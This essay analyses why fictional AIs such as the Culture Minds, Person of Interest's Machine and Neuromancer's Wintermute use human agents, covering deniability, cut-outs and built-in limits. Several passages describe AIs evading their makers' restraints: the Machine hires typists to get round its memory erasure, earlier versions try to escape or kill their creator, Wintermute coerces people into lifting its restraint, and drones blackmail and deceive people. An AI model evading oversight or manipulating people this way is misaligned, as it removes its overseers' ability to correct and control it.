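Robots can replace human agents only if the AI, or something nearly as clever, can work where the job is. The American writer Vernor Vinge ruled this out for parts of the galaxy in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) by making the laws of physics vary from region to region. In the Unthinking Depths, around the galactic centre, hardly any intelligence is possible. Next comes the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. Human brains work there, but true AI doesn't, and nothing travels faster than light. Further out, the Beyond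 allows both AI and faster-than-light travel. The superintelligent Powers live in the outermost region, the Transcend. When a ship travels inwards, its advanced computers deteriorate first, and the brains on board suffer much less.

Human researchers accidentally wake a hostile superintelligence, the Blight. One of their ships escapes with something that could stop it and lands on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond, near the Slow Zone. A Power named Old One wants to know what happened, so it makes an agent, Pham Nuwen, by rebuilding a human from the wreckage of a spaceship, and puts him to work at a communications centre called Relay. The zones don't explain this first assignment very well, since Old One is already in touch with Relay. They matter to the plot after the Blight attacks Relay and kills Old One. In its last moments, Old One loads information into Pham's head, and Pham then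 travels down to the planet.

Old One couldn't have gone itself, because it would have stopped being a Power long before it arrived. A remote-controlled robot would need a good connection and a computer that still worked when the connection was poor. A small local copy of Old One would be stupid, and it couldn't think at all if the ship strayed into the Slow Zone. The agent therefore needs a brain, though not necessarily a natural one. Pham is a sort of manufactured substitute, and for most of the book he doesn't know whether his memories are real. The physics explains why Old One would use a living agent instead of a computer, but not why the agent should be human, although two human children are among the people Pham has to rescue.

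A Power can't overcome this limit by becoming more intelligent, because it loses intelligence as it descends through the zones. The weapon Pham sets off at the end does move the boundary, pushing the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. This destroys the Blight, and the collapse of civilisations in the zone's path kills trillions. Whoever built the weapon could move the zones, and the characters don't know whether the zones are natural. For everyone else in the story, the barrier is as firm as the speed of light, so Vinge's reason for using human agents holds however intelligent the Powers become.

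Vinge also kept the Powers at the edge of the galaxy to leave room for human heroes. He popularised the idea of the technological singularity, the point at which machines cleverer than people make the future impossible to predict, and he thought it a serious problem for writers imagining what came afterwards. He designed the whole setting around keeping the Powers and humans apart, which is probably why it works so well.

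Ordinary physics gives writers a much weaker reason to use human agents. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a machine on Earth can't steer a robot there through an emergency. But it can send a copy of itself, or as much of one as will fit. In *Consider Phlebas*, the hidden Mind can still think even on the closed planet.

The Canadian writer Peter Watts used radiation for this purpose in *Blindsight* (2006). An AI known as the Captain runs the spaceship *Theseus*, which is investigating an alien object called Rorschach. The radiation inside Rorschach makes it almost impossible to operate machines by remote control, and it would kill a human within hours. The crew go in on short trips, and the ship repairs their bodies afterwards. This is a fairly weak reason for sending people, because a ship that can repeatedly repair irradiated humans could probably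 shield a computer.

### People who won't take orders from a machine

*Blindsight* uses a human go-between for a better reason, that the crew don't want an AI in charge. Their official commander is Jukka Sarasti, a vampire. In the novel, vampires were a real species, cleverer than the early humans they preyed on, and scientists have revived them using ancient DNA. The ship's AI, the Captain, rarely communicates directly with anyone but Sarasti.

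Near the end, Sarasti has a seizure and one of the ship's robots drives a spike into his skull. The Captain operates his corpse through the wound, typing with his fingers to tell the narrator, Siri Keeton, that it couldn't control him during the seizure. Siri asks whether Sarasti ever made his own decisions. The Captain replies only that people dislike orders from machines and are happier this way. Siri later describes the pair as some kind of hybrid intelligence, which leaves a little doubt about Sarasti's role, but the Captain clearly wanted someone else to give its orders.

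Sarasti is already the convincing disguise that the second question asks about. The Captain needed a living body that the crew would accept as their commander, not Sarasti's judgement, so an android good enough to fool the ship's doctor would have done just as well. It might have done better, because Sarasti evolved to eat humans and the crew are terrified of him, and Siri becomes convinced, wrongly, that one of them is planning a mutiny.

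A machine that doesn't live with its followers can use a much simpler disguise. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer named Mike leads a lunar revolution as Adam Selene, a politician whom the public knows only from phone calls and video. Daneel, who later poses as an official, can attend meetings in person.

The machine could also try to remove people's distrust. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let volunteers choose between a statistical program's forecasts and human ones. Those who had watched the program make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. But in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. RentAHuman openly advertises that the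 boss is an AI, and hundreds of thousands of people joined, though none of them was risking their life and they could refuse any job. Distrust of machines seems to depend on what is at stake and on the machine's record. A superintelligence could build up a very good record, and distrust would give it a reason to use human agents only for as long as people felt that way.

Two of the human jobs in *Blindsight* are harder to replace. One is reporting what happened, which Sarasti sends Siri home in a shuttle to do before the last battle. When Siri objects that a drone could do it, Sarasti answers that a drone could deliver the data but couldn't convince anyone, because people explain away what they don't want to believe. Siri can tell them that he was there. An android could claim the same, but if people found out what it was, they wouldn't believe the rest of its report.

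Amanda Bates, the ship's soldier, commands a force of robots that fight better when they don't have to wait for her orders. Siri finally understands that she is there to restrain them. An enemy would aim at her first, so she has every reason to avoid starting a fight, and having to go through her slows the robots down. When the ship is lost, she refuses to escape with him, because an officer with a way out wouldn't have the same reason to be careful. The mission's planners distrusted an army that could go to war without risking anyone's life, so a robot commander wouldn't have met their requirement, however well it fought.

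## Deniability and rival powers

In *Blindsight*, the Captain hides behind Sarasti because its crew dislike taking orders from machines. A machine may also have to hide from outsiders. If it sends a robot to kill a general in another country and the general's guards capture the robot, they will soon work out who built it. A captured human assassin would be harder to trace, because he could be working for anybody, or for himself.

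### How a cut-out works

In espionage, a cut-out is a go-between who stops investigators from tracing an operation to whoever ordered it. In the simplest arrangement, he carries messages or money between two people who never meet, and knows only where he collects and where he delivers. If the other side catches him, he can betray two people at most. A case officer, who runs the agents, may use a senior agent as a cut-out so that the others never learn the officer's name. The protection often doesn't last, because people talk under interrogation, so intelligence services train agents to hold out for a fixed time while their colleagues get away.

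In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones planned so that the government could plausibly deny responsibility if anybody uncovered them. Such deniability is hard to maintain. In 1960 the CIA wanted Fidel Castro dead and asked Robert Maheu, a former FBI man, to recruit the gangster Johnny Roselli. Maheu was supposed to say he represented companies that had lost money in Cuba. Both men later testified that Maheu told Roselli the government was behind it.

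In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that deniability, a doctrine meant to protect the United States from foreign reactions, had also come to shield presidents and their senior staff from answering for their decisions. An intermediary can therefore hide an operation from the sponsor's enemies and spare the sponsor some blame at home. Banks's mercenary Zakalwe does both for the Culture.

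### Zakalwe

Special Circumstances resembles a real intelligence service. In *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman describes it as smaller and more secretive than the rest of Contact, and as the closest thing the Culture has to a military body. Diziet Sma is in effect Zakalwe's case officer. She recruits him, briefs him and has to find him when he goes missing.

Before Sma found him, Zakalwe commanded an army in a civil war on his home planet. In the main plot of *Use of Weapons*, Sma needs him to persuade Beychae, an old politician, to come out of retirement and help prevent another war. In return, he wants to know where a woman named Livueta is. When he reaches her, she reveals that he is really Elethiomel, who fought on the other side of the civil war. He had Zakalwe's sister killed, had a chair made from her remains and sent it to Zakalwe, who killed himself. Elethiomel then took his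 name. An essay in Strange Horizons, an online science fiction magazine, argues that he works for the well-meaning Culture to ease his conscience.

His origins make him hard to trace. In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay posted online in 1994, Banks explains that nearly every citizen carries altered genes in every cell, and calls this arguably the most reliable sign of belonging to the Culture. A captor could therefore probably identify a citizen from a blood sample, but a recruit from outside has no such genes to find.

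Zakalwe is harder to deny, though. The Culture stops him ageing at about 30, improves his body in other ways and, after an enemy beheads him, regrows him from the neck down. A sufficiently advanced doctor would find these changes suspicious. He also knows who employs him and could name Sma, which a proper cut-out couldn't do.

The Culture mostly keeps its plans from Zakalwe. As the Strange Horizons essay recounts, some of his missions require him to fail, though nobody tells him so. He complains to Sma that she has had him fight for aristocrats he would gladly have strangled, in wars where the Culture was backing both sides. His ignorance is useful because a commander who thinks he is supposed to win will fight convincingly and, if tortured, can't reveal that he was supposed to lose.

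Zakalwe also bears guilt on the Culture's behalf. Culture citizens can do this sort of work, but it often damages them. Perosteck Balveda, the agent who opposes Horza in *Consider Phlebas*, has herself put into storage after the mission and chooses to die a few months after waking. Sma eventually leaves Contact to live on a less advanced planet and takes only an occasional mission. Zakalwe already has a talent for war and a terrible crime on his conscience when the Culture recruits him. Dynamic Subspace's review *Iain M. Bank's Use of Weapons* argues that he does the dirty work so that others don't have to.

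But hiring someone to do a bad thing doesn't transfer the guilt to them. Courts punish the person who pays an assassin as well as the assassin, and a superintelligence should see why. Sma partly admits this. When Zakalwe asks whether the rules are the same for everybody, she tells him that Special Circumstances deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where normal laws break down. He says this sounds like an excuse for bad behaviour. She replies that perhaps it is, but at least they need one, and many people don't. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, mocks this as liberals soothing their consciences.

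It is also hard for the same agent to keep a secret safe and knowingly share the blame. The less Zakalwe knows about a mission, the safer the secret is, but the less he is to blame for what the mission does. If the Minds plan a defeat and he loses the war believing he was supposed to win, the Minds are mostly responsible for the deaths.

### Gurgeh and the Empire of Azad

In *The Player of Games*, the Minds send Jernau Gurgeh to an empire in the Lesser Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near ours. The Empire shares its name, Azad, with an enormously complicated game. People's results in the game's tournament determine their rank in society, and the winner becomes Emperor. Contact has concluded that the game holds the Empire together, and that the Empire could one day threaten the Culture.

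Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best players, but he is bored, and complains that "the individual is obsolete". Contact offers him a five-year mission, and he hesitates. A small drone called Mawhrin-Skel, which says that Special Circumstances threw it out for its bad character, tempts him to cheat in a match to get a perfect win. It records him cheating and threatens to release the recording unless he accepts the mission and uses his position to get it reinstated. The reader learns only at the end that Mawhrin-Skel was working for Special Circumstances all along, and that it accompanied him to Azad as Flere-Imsaho, the fussy drone he thought was only a translator.

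The Azadians expect Gurgeh to lose early, but he keeps winning, even as the Empire starts to affect him. He stops speaking Marain, the Culture's language, which the Minds designed to encourage certain ways of thinking, and begins to dream in the local language. Jacobs points out that Gurgeh realises he is playing as the Culture, with a board arranged in its loose, leaderless pattern, only after he has spent some time speaking Marain again. In the final match he faces the Emperor, Nicosar, who arranges his pieces like the Empire.

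Gurgeh wins. Nicosar has the spectators massacred and dies trying to kill Gurgeh, and the Empire collapses. Afterwards, Flere-Imsaho tells Gurgeh that it had warned Nicosar before the match that the Culture would move in and break up the Empire if Gurgeh won.

The Culture could presumably have defeated Azad's fleet, but conquest would have confirmed the Empire's belief that the strong should rule the weak, and left the Culture with a resentful population to govern. The Empire justifies its rulers by claiming that the game measures fitness to rule. When a foreigner from a society without rulers beats them all, either the game doesn't measure this or the foreigner's way of life is better than theirs, and both conclusions would destroy the Emperor's authority.

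If a drone had beaten Nicosar, the Empire could have dismissed the defeat much more easily by saying the drone was only a calculator. The Azadians already have a low opinion of machines, so Flere-Imsaho has to wear a bulky old casing to look primitive. Similarly, people went on playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and they did not take his loss as evidence of a defective character.

The Azadians know that Gurgeh comes from the Culture, so he isn't a cut-out as Zakalwe is. The Culture hides its purpose in sending him, most effectively by not telling him what it is. If the Azadians interrogated him, he could tell them only that he had come to play a game.

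The plot gives less reason to use a real human than it seems to. The Minds can make bodies that pass for human, and the Azadians, who are fooled by a drone's old casing, would hardly detect one. Such a body could play better than Gurgeh and would never be tempted by the Empire's way of thinking. It might still be a poor choice, because if the Azadians found out afterwards, the victory would look like a machine's trick. Using a real human avoids that risk. It also makes the demonstration honest, if the Minds care about that, since somebody raised in the Culture really did beat the Empire's best player. That honesty is hard to reconcile with blackmailing Gurgeh, although the Minds most needed to convince the Azadians, not him.

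### Rivals who can hit back

Azad couldn't seriously hurt the Culture, and the Culture would have little reason to hide its actions if nobody could punish it. But Banks told SFX that he wrote *Matter* (2008) partly to show that the Culture is not omnipotent and "has peers", with much older civilisations beyond them. In his 1994 essay, he puts the number of major space-faring civilisations at a few dozen. Even when a lesser society wants to join the Culture, Banks writes, Contact considers whether this would upset other interested parties nearby.

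*Matter* shows how this restraint affects one agent, Djan Seriy Anaplian, who works for Special Circumstances. She is a king's daughter who grew up on Sursamen, a Shellworld, which is an artificial planet of concentric levels with a different people living on each. A hierarchy of more advanced aliens supervises her people, and near the top are the Morthanveld, who are about as powerful as the Culture. When her father is murdered and she wants to go home, Special Circumstances removes or disables much of the equipment built into her body, because the Morthanveld would object to a fully armed Culture agent travelling through their space.

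Anaplian is openly from the Culture. Her restrictions work like an arms-control agreement, allowing her to visit if she leaves her weapons behind. That could explain why the Culture would send a human rather than a warship, since even a dangerous human can do only limited damage, and the Morthanveld can check what she is carrying.

But the Culture cheats. A drone friend of Anaplian's smuggles itself along, disguised as a sex toy. A ship that has supposedly left the Culture then picks her up, helps restore her abilities, and joins the mission on Sursamen in a built body called Pone Hippinse, which passes for an ordinary man. *Excession* has a similar trick on a much larger scale, in which an enormous ship called the *Sleeper Service* spends decades pretending to have dropped out of Culture society while it secretly builds a war fleet. Machines can evidently serve as deniable agents too, as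 long as they can plausibly claim to have left the Culture.

### Chel

In the backstory of *Look to Windward*, the Culture's Minds considered the Chelgrians' strict caste system an obstacle to the species' development, so Contact secretly encouraged a movement for equality. The result was a civil war that killed billions, and the Culture admitted its part in causing it.

The Culture's involvement came out because it confessed. As far as the story tells us, its methods had stayed hidden until then, and a more ruthless power might have kept quiet. Banks told Roberts that the lesson went into the Culture's statistics and made it less willing to take risks later. He also thought the disaster was nearly unique. Jacobs offers a less comforting interpretation, that the Minds can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs but are much worse at predicting how outsiders will behave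 in a conflict.

After the Culture's confession, some Chelgrians plan to destroy one of its Orbitals, along with its billions of inhabitants, in revenge. They can't attack openly, so they send a grieving soldier called Quilan, supposedly to persuade a famous composer to come home. His commanders have locked away his memories of the real plan, which return only in stages, so at first he can't give it away. Helpers whom the book never identifies supply technology that the Chelgrians couldn't have made. The Culture thus becomes the target of its own methods, with a stronger power apparently hiding behind a weaker one.

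Special Circumstances prevents the attack and then sends an assassin after one of the conspirators. Jacobs describes the assassin as an artificial and at least partly sentient "terror weapon" in the shape of a Chelgrian female, and it gets close enough to its target to kill him. If the Culture can build a convincing Chelgrian, it could presumably build a convincing Zakalwe.

### How much suspicion a human agent avoids

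Suppose someone assassinates a dictator and a rival civilisation wonders whether the Culture did it. Before looking at the assassin, the rival thinks the chance is one in ten (an invented figure), so the odds are 1 to 9.

The assassin is evidence, and its strength is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of finding such an assassin if the Culture was responsible, divided by the probability of finding one if somebody else was. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

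new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If advanced machines are 50 times as likely to appear in the Culture's operations as in other people's, the odds become 50 to 9, and the probability is 50/59, or about 85%.

| Assassin | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability that the Culture did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 50 | 50 to 9 | 85% |
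| Local human | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Local human, once the practice is known | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |

A local human barely raises suspicion at first, but the advantage shrinks once a rival power learns that the Culture hires locals. A Culture citizen, with altered genes in every cell, might be nearly as incriminating as a machine.

Whether a 53% probability of guilt is dangerous for the Culture depends on what the rival could gain or lose by punishing it. Let *B* be the rival's gain from punishing the Culture if it is guilty, and *C* its loss if the Culture is innocent. If the probability of guilt is *p*, the rival gains on average from punishment when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the Culture can no longer safely use a hired local. If *C* is three times *B*, the threshold is 75%, so the rival tolerates the local assassin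 but still punishes the Culture for sending a machine.

A cut-out also provides less deniability the more it is used. Suppose the rival finds four assassinations that must share a sponsor, each with a local assassin and a ratio of 2. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined ratio is 2⁴ = 16, and the probability rises to 64%. But the Culture benefits if other powers copy it. If hired locals became five times as common in their operations, the ratio for a known practice would fall from 10 back to 2.

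The calculation leaves out motive, which may be the Culture's biggest problem. If a caste system suddenly faces a well-organised movement for equality, any informed observer will suspect the Culture, whoever leads the movement. If motive alone makes the starting odds of Culture involvement even, a local human with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability to 67%. Special Circumstances could disguise its aims by backing both sides, as it does in some of Zakalwe's wars, but that gets more people killed.

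### Would a machine-built body work as well?

Deniability is a good reason to use humans only if the rivals can punish the Culture, can't see through the disguise, and are less likely to blame the Culture for what a human does than for what a machine does.

The second condition is awkward for the Culture because a human agent is safer than a machine-built body only against rivals who can detect an artificial body but can't trace a recruited human. A much weaker opponent can't see through a good disguise. In *Inversions* (1998), most readers take a king's foreign doctor to be a Special Circumstances agent, though Banks never says so in the book. Nobody at a court without electricity could distinguish her from a well-made android. A much stronger rival might trace the human as easily as the machine, by following the ship that dropped him off or reading his memories.

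A real person has the advantage of a past, which is hard to counterfeit. Zakalwe grew up somewhere, in a family that other people remember, and a suspicious investigator can check. The Minds could grow a body with the right genes, but they would also have to plant records and false memories in a whole town. As the imitation neared perfection, they would be close to making another human being and giving him a childhood, so recruiting an existing person is simpler. Recruitment probably isn't essential, since the Minds could often give a built body the identity of somebody who had disappeared, much as Elethiomel took over Zakalwe's.

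The third condition depends partly on whether the rival regards machines as people. In the Culture, drones are people and can be criminals or deserters on their own account. Many of its neighbours would instead treat a drone as property and blame the owner for what it did, as we would with a dangerous dog. A human who kills a dictator seems to have made his own choice. If the rivals came to regard drones as people, the Culture could disown a drone as easily as a human, and would need fewer human agents.

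Rivals may also prefer to ignore what they know. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly because public anger might have pushed it towards war with the Soviet Union. Similarly, the Morthanveld might guess who hired Zakalwe and say nothing, because an accusation would force them to respond. A human agent would then be acceptable because both sides had settled on a rule that tolerates a man but not a warship. The rule doesn't depend on fooling anyone, so it could survive however clever both sides became. This is the most durable version of the deniability explanation, but it rests on a convention, and the two powers could just as well agree to overlook small drones.

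Deniability therefore explains the use of human agents only while an AI has rivals of equal power, which is a fairly demanding condition. This explanation suits the Culture better than most fictional AIs because the Culture has such rivals. An AI without them would have only its own people to hide its actions from.

### Using people

Even if this reason for using human agents works, it may be wrong to act on it. Dynamic Subspace objects that the Culture uses Zakalwe as a tool, and that he and the Culture treat the people they manipulate as means to an end. The Culture leaves some worlds untouched for comparison, but the reviewer doubts that the Minds could have enough past cases to predict what will work in the next war, since every war has its own causes and customs. The Culture's failure with Chel gives this doubt some support, though one failure is weak evidence about a success rate.

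Critics often compare the Culture's hidden dirty work to Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a perfect city depends on the misery of one locked-up child. Jacobs thinks Special Circumstances is Banks's version of the child's closet, while Dynamic Subspace compares Zakalwe to the bargain that sustains the city. Unlike the child, Zakalwe can leave, gets paid and often enjoys his work. The review credits him with taking responsibility for what he does.

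His consent means less than it appears to, though, because Special Circumstances lies to him about which side he is on. Gurgeh's means even less, since an agent of the people he was agreeing to help had blackmailed him. An agent who knew everything could reveal it under interrogation, so the more secrecy a mission requires, the less the Culture can tell him and the less he can properly agree to.

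Banks defended the Culture's interference in general. *In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (Wilson, 2008) reports his view that, with statistics supporting its interference, the Culture would be wrong to do nothing. He added that it wants nothing from the people it interferes with except some peace of mind.

He was much less comfortable with the methods. In a 2010 reader interview in GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, he rejected the idea that you ever have to do bad things to achieve good ones. He called it a slippery slope, and pointed out that many of those who ran the Soviet gulags had at first believed they were building a better society. He wished the Culture kept to his principle, but Special Circumstances sometimes decides that something needs to be done. That same year, he described Zakalwe's work to Roberts as dirty but justified. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless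 he meant that the work was justified by the Culture's standards, not his own.

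## Limits built into the machine

The Morthanveld can make the Culture disarm an agent because they are strong enough to object. Treaties like that restrict a machine from outside, but its makers can also restrict it from the start by limiting what it may know, say or do. A writer can then give people the jobs the machine is forbidden to do. Asimov's Three Laws limit what a robot may do. The Machine in *Person of Interest* may say almost nothing, and the AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* must not know one particular word.

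### What Finch lets out

According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, the Machine draws on the databases of the National Security Agency and Interpol, and on camera footage, phone calls, GPS positions, emails, purchases and social media. It uses these to predict who is about to be involved in planned violence, but it can't foresee unplanned violence such as a bar fight.

The Machine sorts the cases into two lists. Relevant cases threaten national security, and for these it slips the person's Social Security number into an FBI or NSA report with no sign of where the number came from. The agents who act on it know the source only as "Research". All other planned violence counts as irrelevant, and the Machine deletes that list every midnight.

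Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, couldn't stand this. Before the government received the system in 2009, he secretly added a back door that sent him the irrelevant numbers. Finch found it the following year, told Ingram that they couldn't save everybody, and suspended it. The next number on the screen was Ingram's. Thirteen days later he died in a bombing that government agents had arranged to silence him, and Finch switched the back door on again. The system now uses it to ring payphones in New York and give Finch the coded titles of library books, whose shelf numbers combine into a Social Security number.

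Finch could have asked for names, recordings and reasons, but he has three motives for accepting only numbers. One is privacy. *Person of Interest: Nothing to Hide* (2025), a recap on the discussion site MetaFilter, describes the team protecting Wayne Kruger, who sells people's personal details. When Reese remarks that this sounds like what Finch does, Finch answers that the Machine passes on only numbers. Jonathan Nolan, the show's creator, made a similar point to Smithsonian magazine when he compared the Machine to Gmail, whose users let a program scan their emails because no human will read them. The defence is only half convincing, since Reese breaks into people's homes as soon as he has their number, but the limit does protect the millions of people whose numbers the Machine never gives out.

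Finch also fears abuse, since officials who could question the Machine could ask it about their opponents. TV Obsessive, a television criticism website, points out that Finch shut everyone out of the Machine, including himself, because he thought nobody could be trusted with that much power.

Finch fears the Machine. He built 43 versions, and 42 of them tried to escape, to kill him or to kill one another. The last one cared about people, but it also began rewriting its own code to look after him. He told Ingram that letting it grow beyond its design was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

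### One number in New York

In the team's first case, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Pilot*, the Machine reduces its whole analysis to nine digits. Finch uses them to identify Diane Hansen, an assistant district attorney, and find her photograph. He doesn't know whether she will kill somebody or die, or whether it will happen in a week or in five minutes.

Reese breaks into her flat, copies her files, hides a camera and turns her phone into a microphone. His two suspects are Wheeler, a colleague she used to date, and Lawrence Pope, whom she is prosecuting for murder. Then he listens in as she visits Pope in jail. She tells Pope she thinks he is innocent, guesses that his younger brother saw the real killers, and offers to protect them both. Reese concludes that the real killers will come for her.

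In fact she is running them. They are corrupt policemen who plan to murder Wheeler. Reese saves Wheeler and his young son, kills the policeman who leads the gang, and exposes Hansen in open court. He also blackmails another of the policemen, Lionel Fusco, into becoming his informant.

The Machine decided whom to name and when, and left everything else to Reese and Finch, including whether to get involved, whom to suspect, and which laws to break. They also decided that the policeman should die and that Hansen should face a court. They were wrong about Hansen for most of the episode, and one more word from the Machine, "perpetrator", would have corrected them.

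The Machine could have labeled each person a victim or a perpetrator. It scores everyone as a possible victim, using factors such as how easy they are to find and defend, and as a possible perpetrator, using factors such as motive and capability. But Kruger scores high on both, and at the end of the episode he threatens one man with a gun and is then shot dead by another, so either label would have been wrong about him.

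Labels also change what people do. The government's list implies one, because everybody on it is supposed to be a threat to the country. PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, an essay by the critic Abigail Nussbaum, describes how Sameen Shaw, then a government operative, cavalierly executes the people whom "Research" names. Reese gets the same nine digits but doesn't know what they mean, so he has to find out before he hurts anyone. That is probably a better reason than privacy for leaving the label out.

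The Machine says so little, though, that people can misread its warnings. In the third-season episode "4C", it names Owen Matthews because an assassin's plan to kill him would bring down an airliner. The government agency that receives the number thinks the Machine is warning that his testimony would embarrass the country, so the Machine itself has to put Reese on the plane.

### How much fits into a number

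Information theory measures a message by how many possibilities it rules out. Picking out one of *N* equally likely possibilities conveys log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When Finch shows Reese the crowds in New York, he says there are eight million people. Log₂ of eight million is about 22.9, so 23 well-chosen questions are enough to identify any one of them.

The same formula works for other choices the Machine makes.

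| What the Machine picks | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Victim or perpetrator (which it withholds) | 2 | 1 |
| The direction of a gunman, as on a clock face | 12 | 3.6 |
| The hour of the week when the phone rings | 168 | 7.4 |
| One New Yorker | 8,000,000 | 22.9 |

The clock face comes from the last episode of the second season. *Person of Interest: God Mode* (2024) recounts how the Machine, which is temporarily giving Reese its full help, says "4 o'clock" into his ear. After a few seconds he turns and shoots a hired gunman, to his own surprise. A message of 3.6 bits can lead to a man's death if the listener shoots well and follows instructions. The number of bits depends on how many alternatives there are, not on the message's consequences, so a narrow channel limits how much a machine can explain without limiting how much harm follows.

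The Machine doesn't choose all 23 bits, however. If a single murder is coming and the Machine reports it honestly, the murderer has determined the answer. The Machine can choose only when several answers would be true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten New Yorkers deserve a warning each week and the team can handle only one. Choosing among the ten gives the Machine 3.3 bits a week. Over a year, it could choose any of 10⁵² sequences of cases without giving Finch a single false number.

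Some of those cases bring in new staff. Shaw's number comes up when her employers try to kill her, and she later joins the team. The final season reveals that the Machine has recruited a second team from three people Finch and Reese had once investigated because their numbers came up. The Machine may have planned this or may only have used the people available, but its list of people in trouble also gives it potential recruits who will owe it a favour.

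### The congressman

"Death Benefit", which CBS first broadcast on 15 April 2014, shows how much can follow from a nine-digit number. The number belongs to Roger McCourt, a congressman who chairs the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Reese fires a few shots near McCourt so that the Secret Service will assign him a bodyguard, then takes the bodyguard's place. Armed men from Decima, a private intelligence company, soon attack, and Reese drives off with McCourt to keep him safe.

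Finch reads a captured Decima man's phone and finds orders to protect McCourt, a congressman. The prisoner says only Reese and Finch have come after McCourt. McCourt admits Decima has been giving him stock tips for fast-tracking a law that would hand the government's surveillance feeds to Samaritan, a rival AI. Reese realizes that he is the threat to McCourt's life. He asks Finch whether the Machine would send them a number because it wanted the person dead. Finch says it might, if one death would save many people.

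Hansen's number contained just as much information as McCourt's. The team inferred the rest of the message from what they already knew: that the Machine foresees consequences and wants to save lives, and that, in Finch's words, its information is incomplete but never wrong. When they found a man whom nobody else was threatening and whose law would do terrible damage, they could infer an order to kill him. It is less certain that they were right, since the Machine could have hoped that they would change McCourt's mind or expose his share dealing. Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* calls the number a directive to kill him, which is how the characters take it.

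Even so, this prediction is odd. McCourt was in danger only because the Machine had told Reese that he was, whereas Hansen's gang would have gone after Wheeler even if the Machine had never called a payphone.

Shaw thinks they should trust the Machine and kill Congressman McCourt. Finch, who once told the Machine over a game of chess that people are not pieces to be sacrificed, refuses to kill anybody. He offers McCourt money to drop the bill, but McCourt won't take it. Reese confronts McCourt with his gun drawn and lets him live. McCourt then pushes the law through, and Decima gets a one-day trial with New York's surveillance feeds. Decima first asks Samaritan to find Finch. Root later tells Reese and Finch that Samaritan exists because they spared McCourt.

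So people made the final decision, and in the story they suffered badly for it. The decision was harder because the Machine could communicate so little that it couldn't give a reason. They had to either trust the Machine and kill a man or ignore the best forecaster in the world. Finch might have chosen better if he had let the Machine argue its case, but a machine that clever might also have persuaded him to do anything.

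### Memory on paper

Finch's other major limit on the Machine is a nightly erasure. At midnight it deletes its memories and personality along with the irrelevant list, then restarts 1.618 seconds later with its basic code and the relevant numbers. Finch did this to stop it from developing into something like a person who was fond of him. Ingram thought the erasure was cruel.

The Machine gets round the nightly loss of its memories by employing typists. In "Zero Day", Finch and Reese receive the number of Ernest Thornhill, a businessman who appeared from nowhere six months earlier, opened a bank account with one penny and turned it into $20 million. He has been buying payphone companies, and his employees, who have never met him, spend their days typing pages of gibberish from old-fashioned printouts into computers. Finch finds that the only photograph of Thornhill is a composite of three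 faces, recognises his own algorithm, and realises that the Machine invented him. The pages are the Machine's memories, which it prints out each day before midnight and the typists re-enter the next day. miss-lapin's *Person of Interest: Zero Day* (2024), another MetaFilter recap, quotes the episode's description of the arrangement as "an external hard drive made up of people and paper".

Finch had believed that he'd made the Machine too unimaginative to invent a false identity, but it invented one and used it to get around his limit. The people who helped it didn't know what they were typing. They would have been hard to recruit for a plot to free an AI, but they were easy to hire for data entry.

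This is a rather weak reason for employing people. The Machine already runs a company, trades shares and buys telephones, so it could surely rent a computer somewhere and store its memories there. It needs typists only if Finch's erasure reaches every electronic copy and he overlooked printouts. Typing is also slow. Fifty typists (an invented figure), each entering five characters a second for eight hours, would enter 7.2 million characters a day, about as much data as two or three phone photographs. The Machine would have to leave out nearly everything it had seen.

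### The word Wintermute can't know

The limit is tighter in Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Wintermute, an AI owned by the rich and decaying Tessier-Ashpool family, wants to merge with the family's other AI, but its hardware and programming prevent this. To remove the restraint, somebody must break through the family's electronic defences while somebody else speaks a password to a computer terminal in the family's mansion in orbit. Wintermute's makers built it so that it can't know the password, because the restraint would be pointless if it could work the word out itself.

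Wintermute therefore needs people, and it treats them badly. It rebuilds a shattered soldier into an obedient officer called Armitage, who hires the rest of the team. The most important is Case, a hacker who can't work because former employers damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for the cure but has the surgeons leave sacs of slow poison in Case's blood vessels, so that he will lose his talent again unless he finishes the job. Case finally persuades 3Jane, a daughter of the family, to say the password.

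Wintermute can act physically through machines. When agents of the Turing police, who stop AIs from growing too powerful, arrest Case, it kills them with the help of a gardening robot. An android that passes for human wouldn't solve its problem, because an android under Wintermute's control couldn't know the word either. It needs a separate mind that can know something Wintermute is barred from knowing, which is one of the best reasons in fiction for using a human. An independent AI would also do, if the Turing police had left any and Wintermute could trust one.

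Case's job is to remove the limit that makes him necessary. Once he succeeds, the merged AI no longer needs him, so it pays him and lets him go.

The Machine uses a smaller version of the same trick when its creators' enemies are closing in. It is not allowed to tell anyone where it is. When Reese asks for help finding Finch, it sends him the code for a library book, and behind the book he finds a safe containing a map of three possible sites. Reese works out that the Machine can't tell him the answer outright, so it has sent him to look. A rule against stating a fact doesn't cover hints, and a machine that understands people well can always find another hint to give.

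### With the limits off

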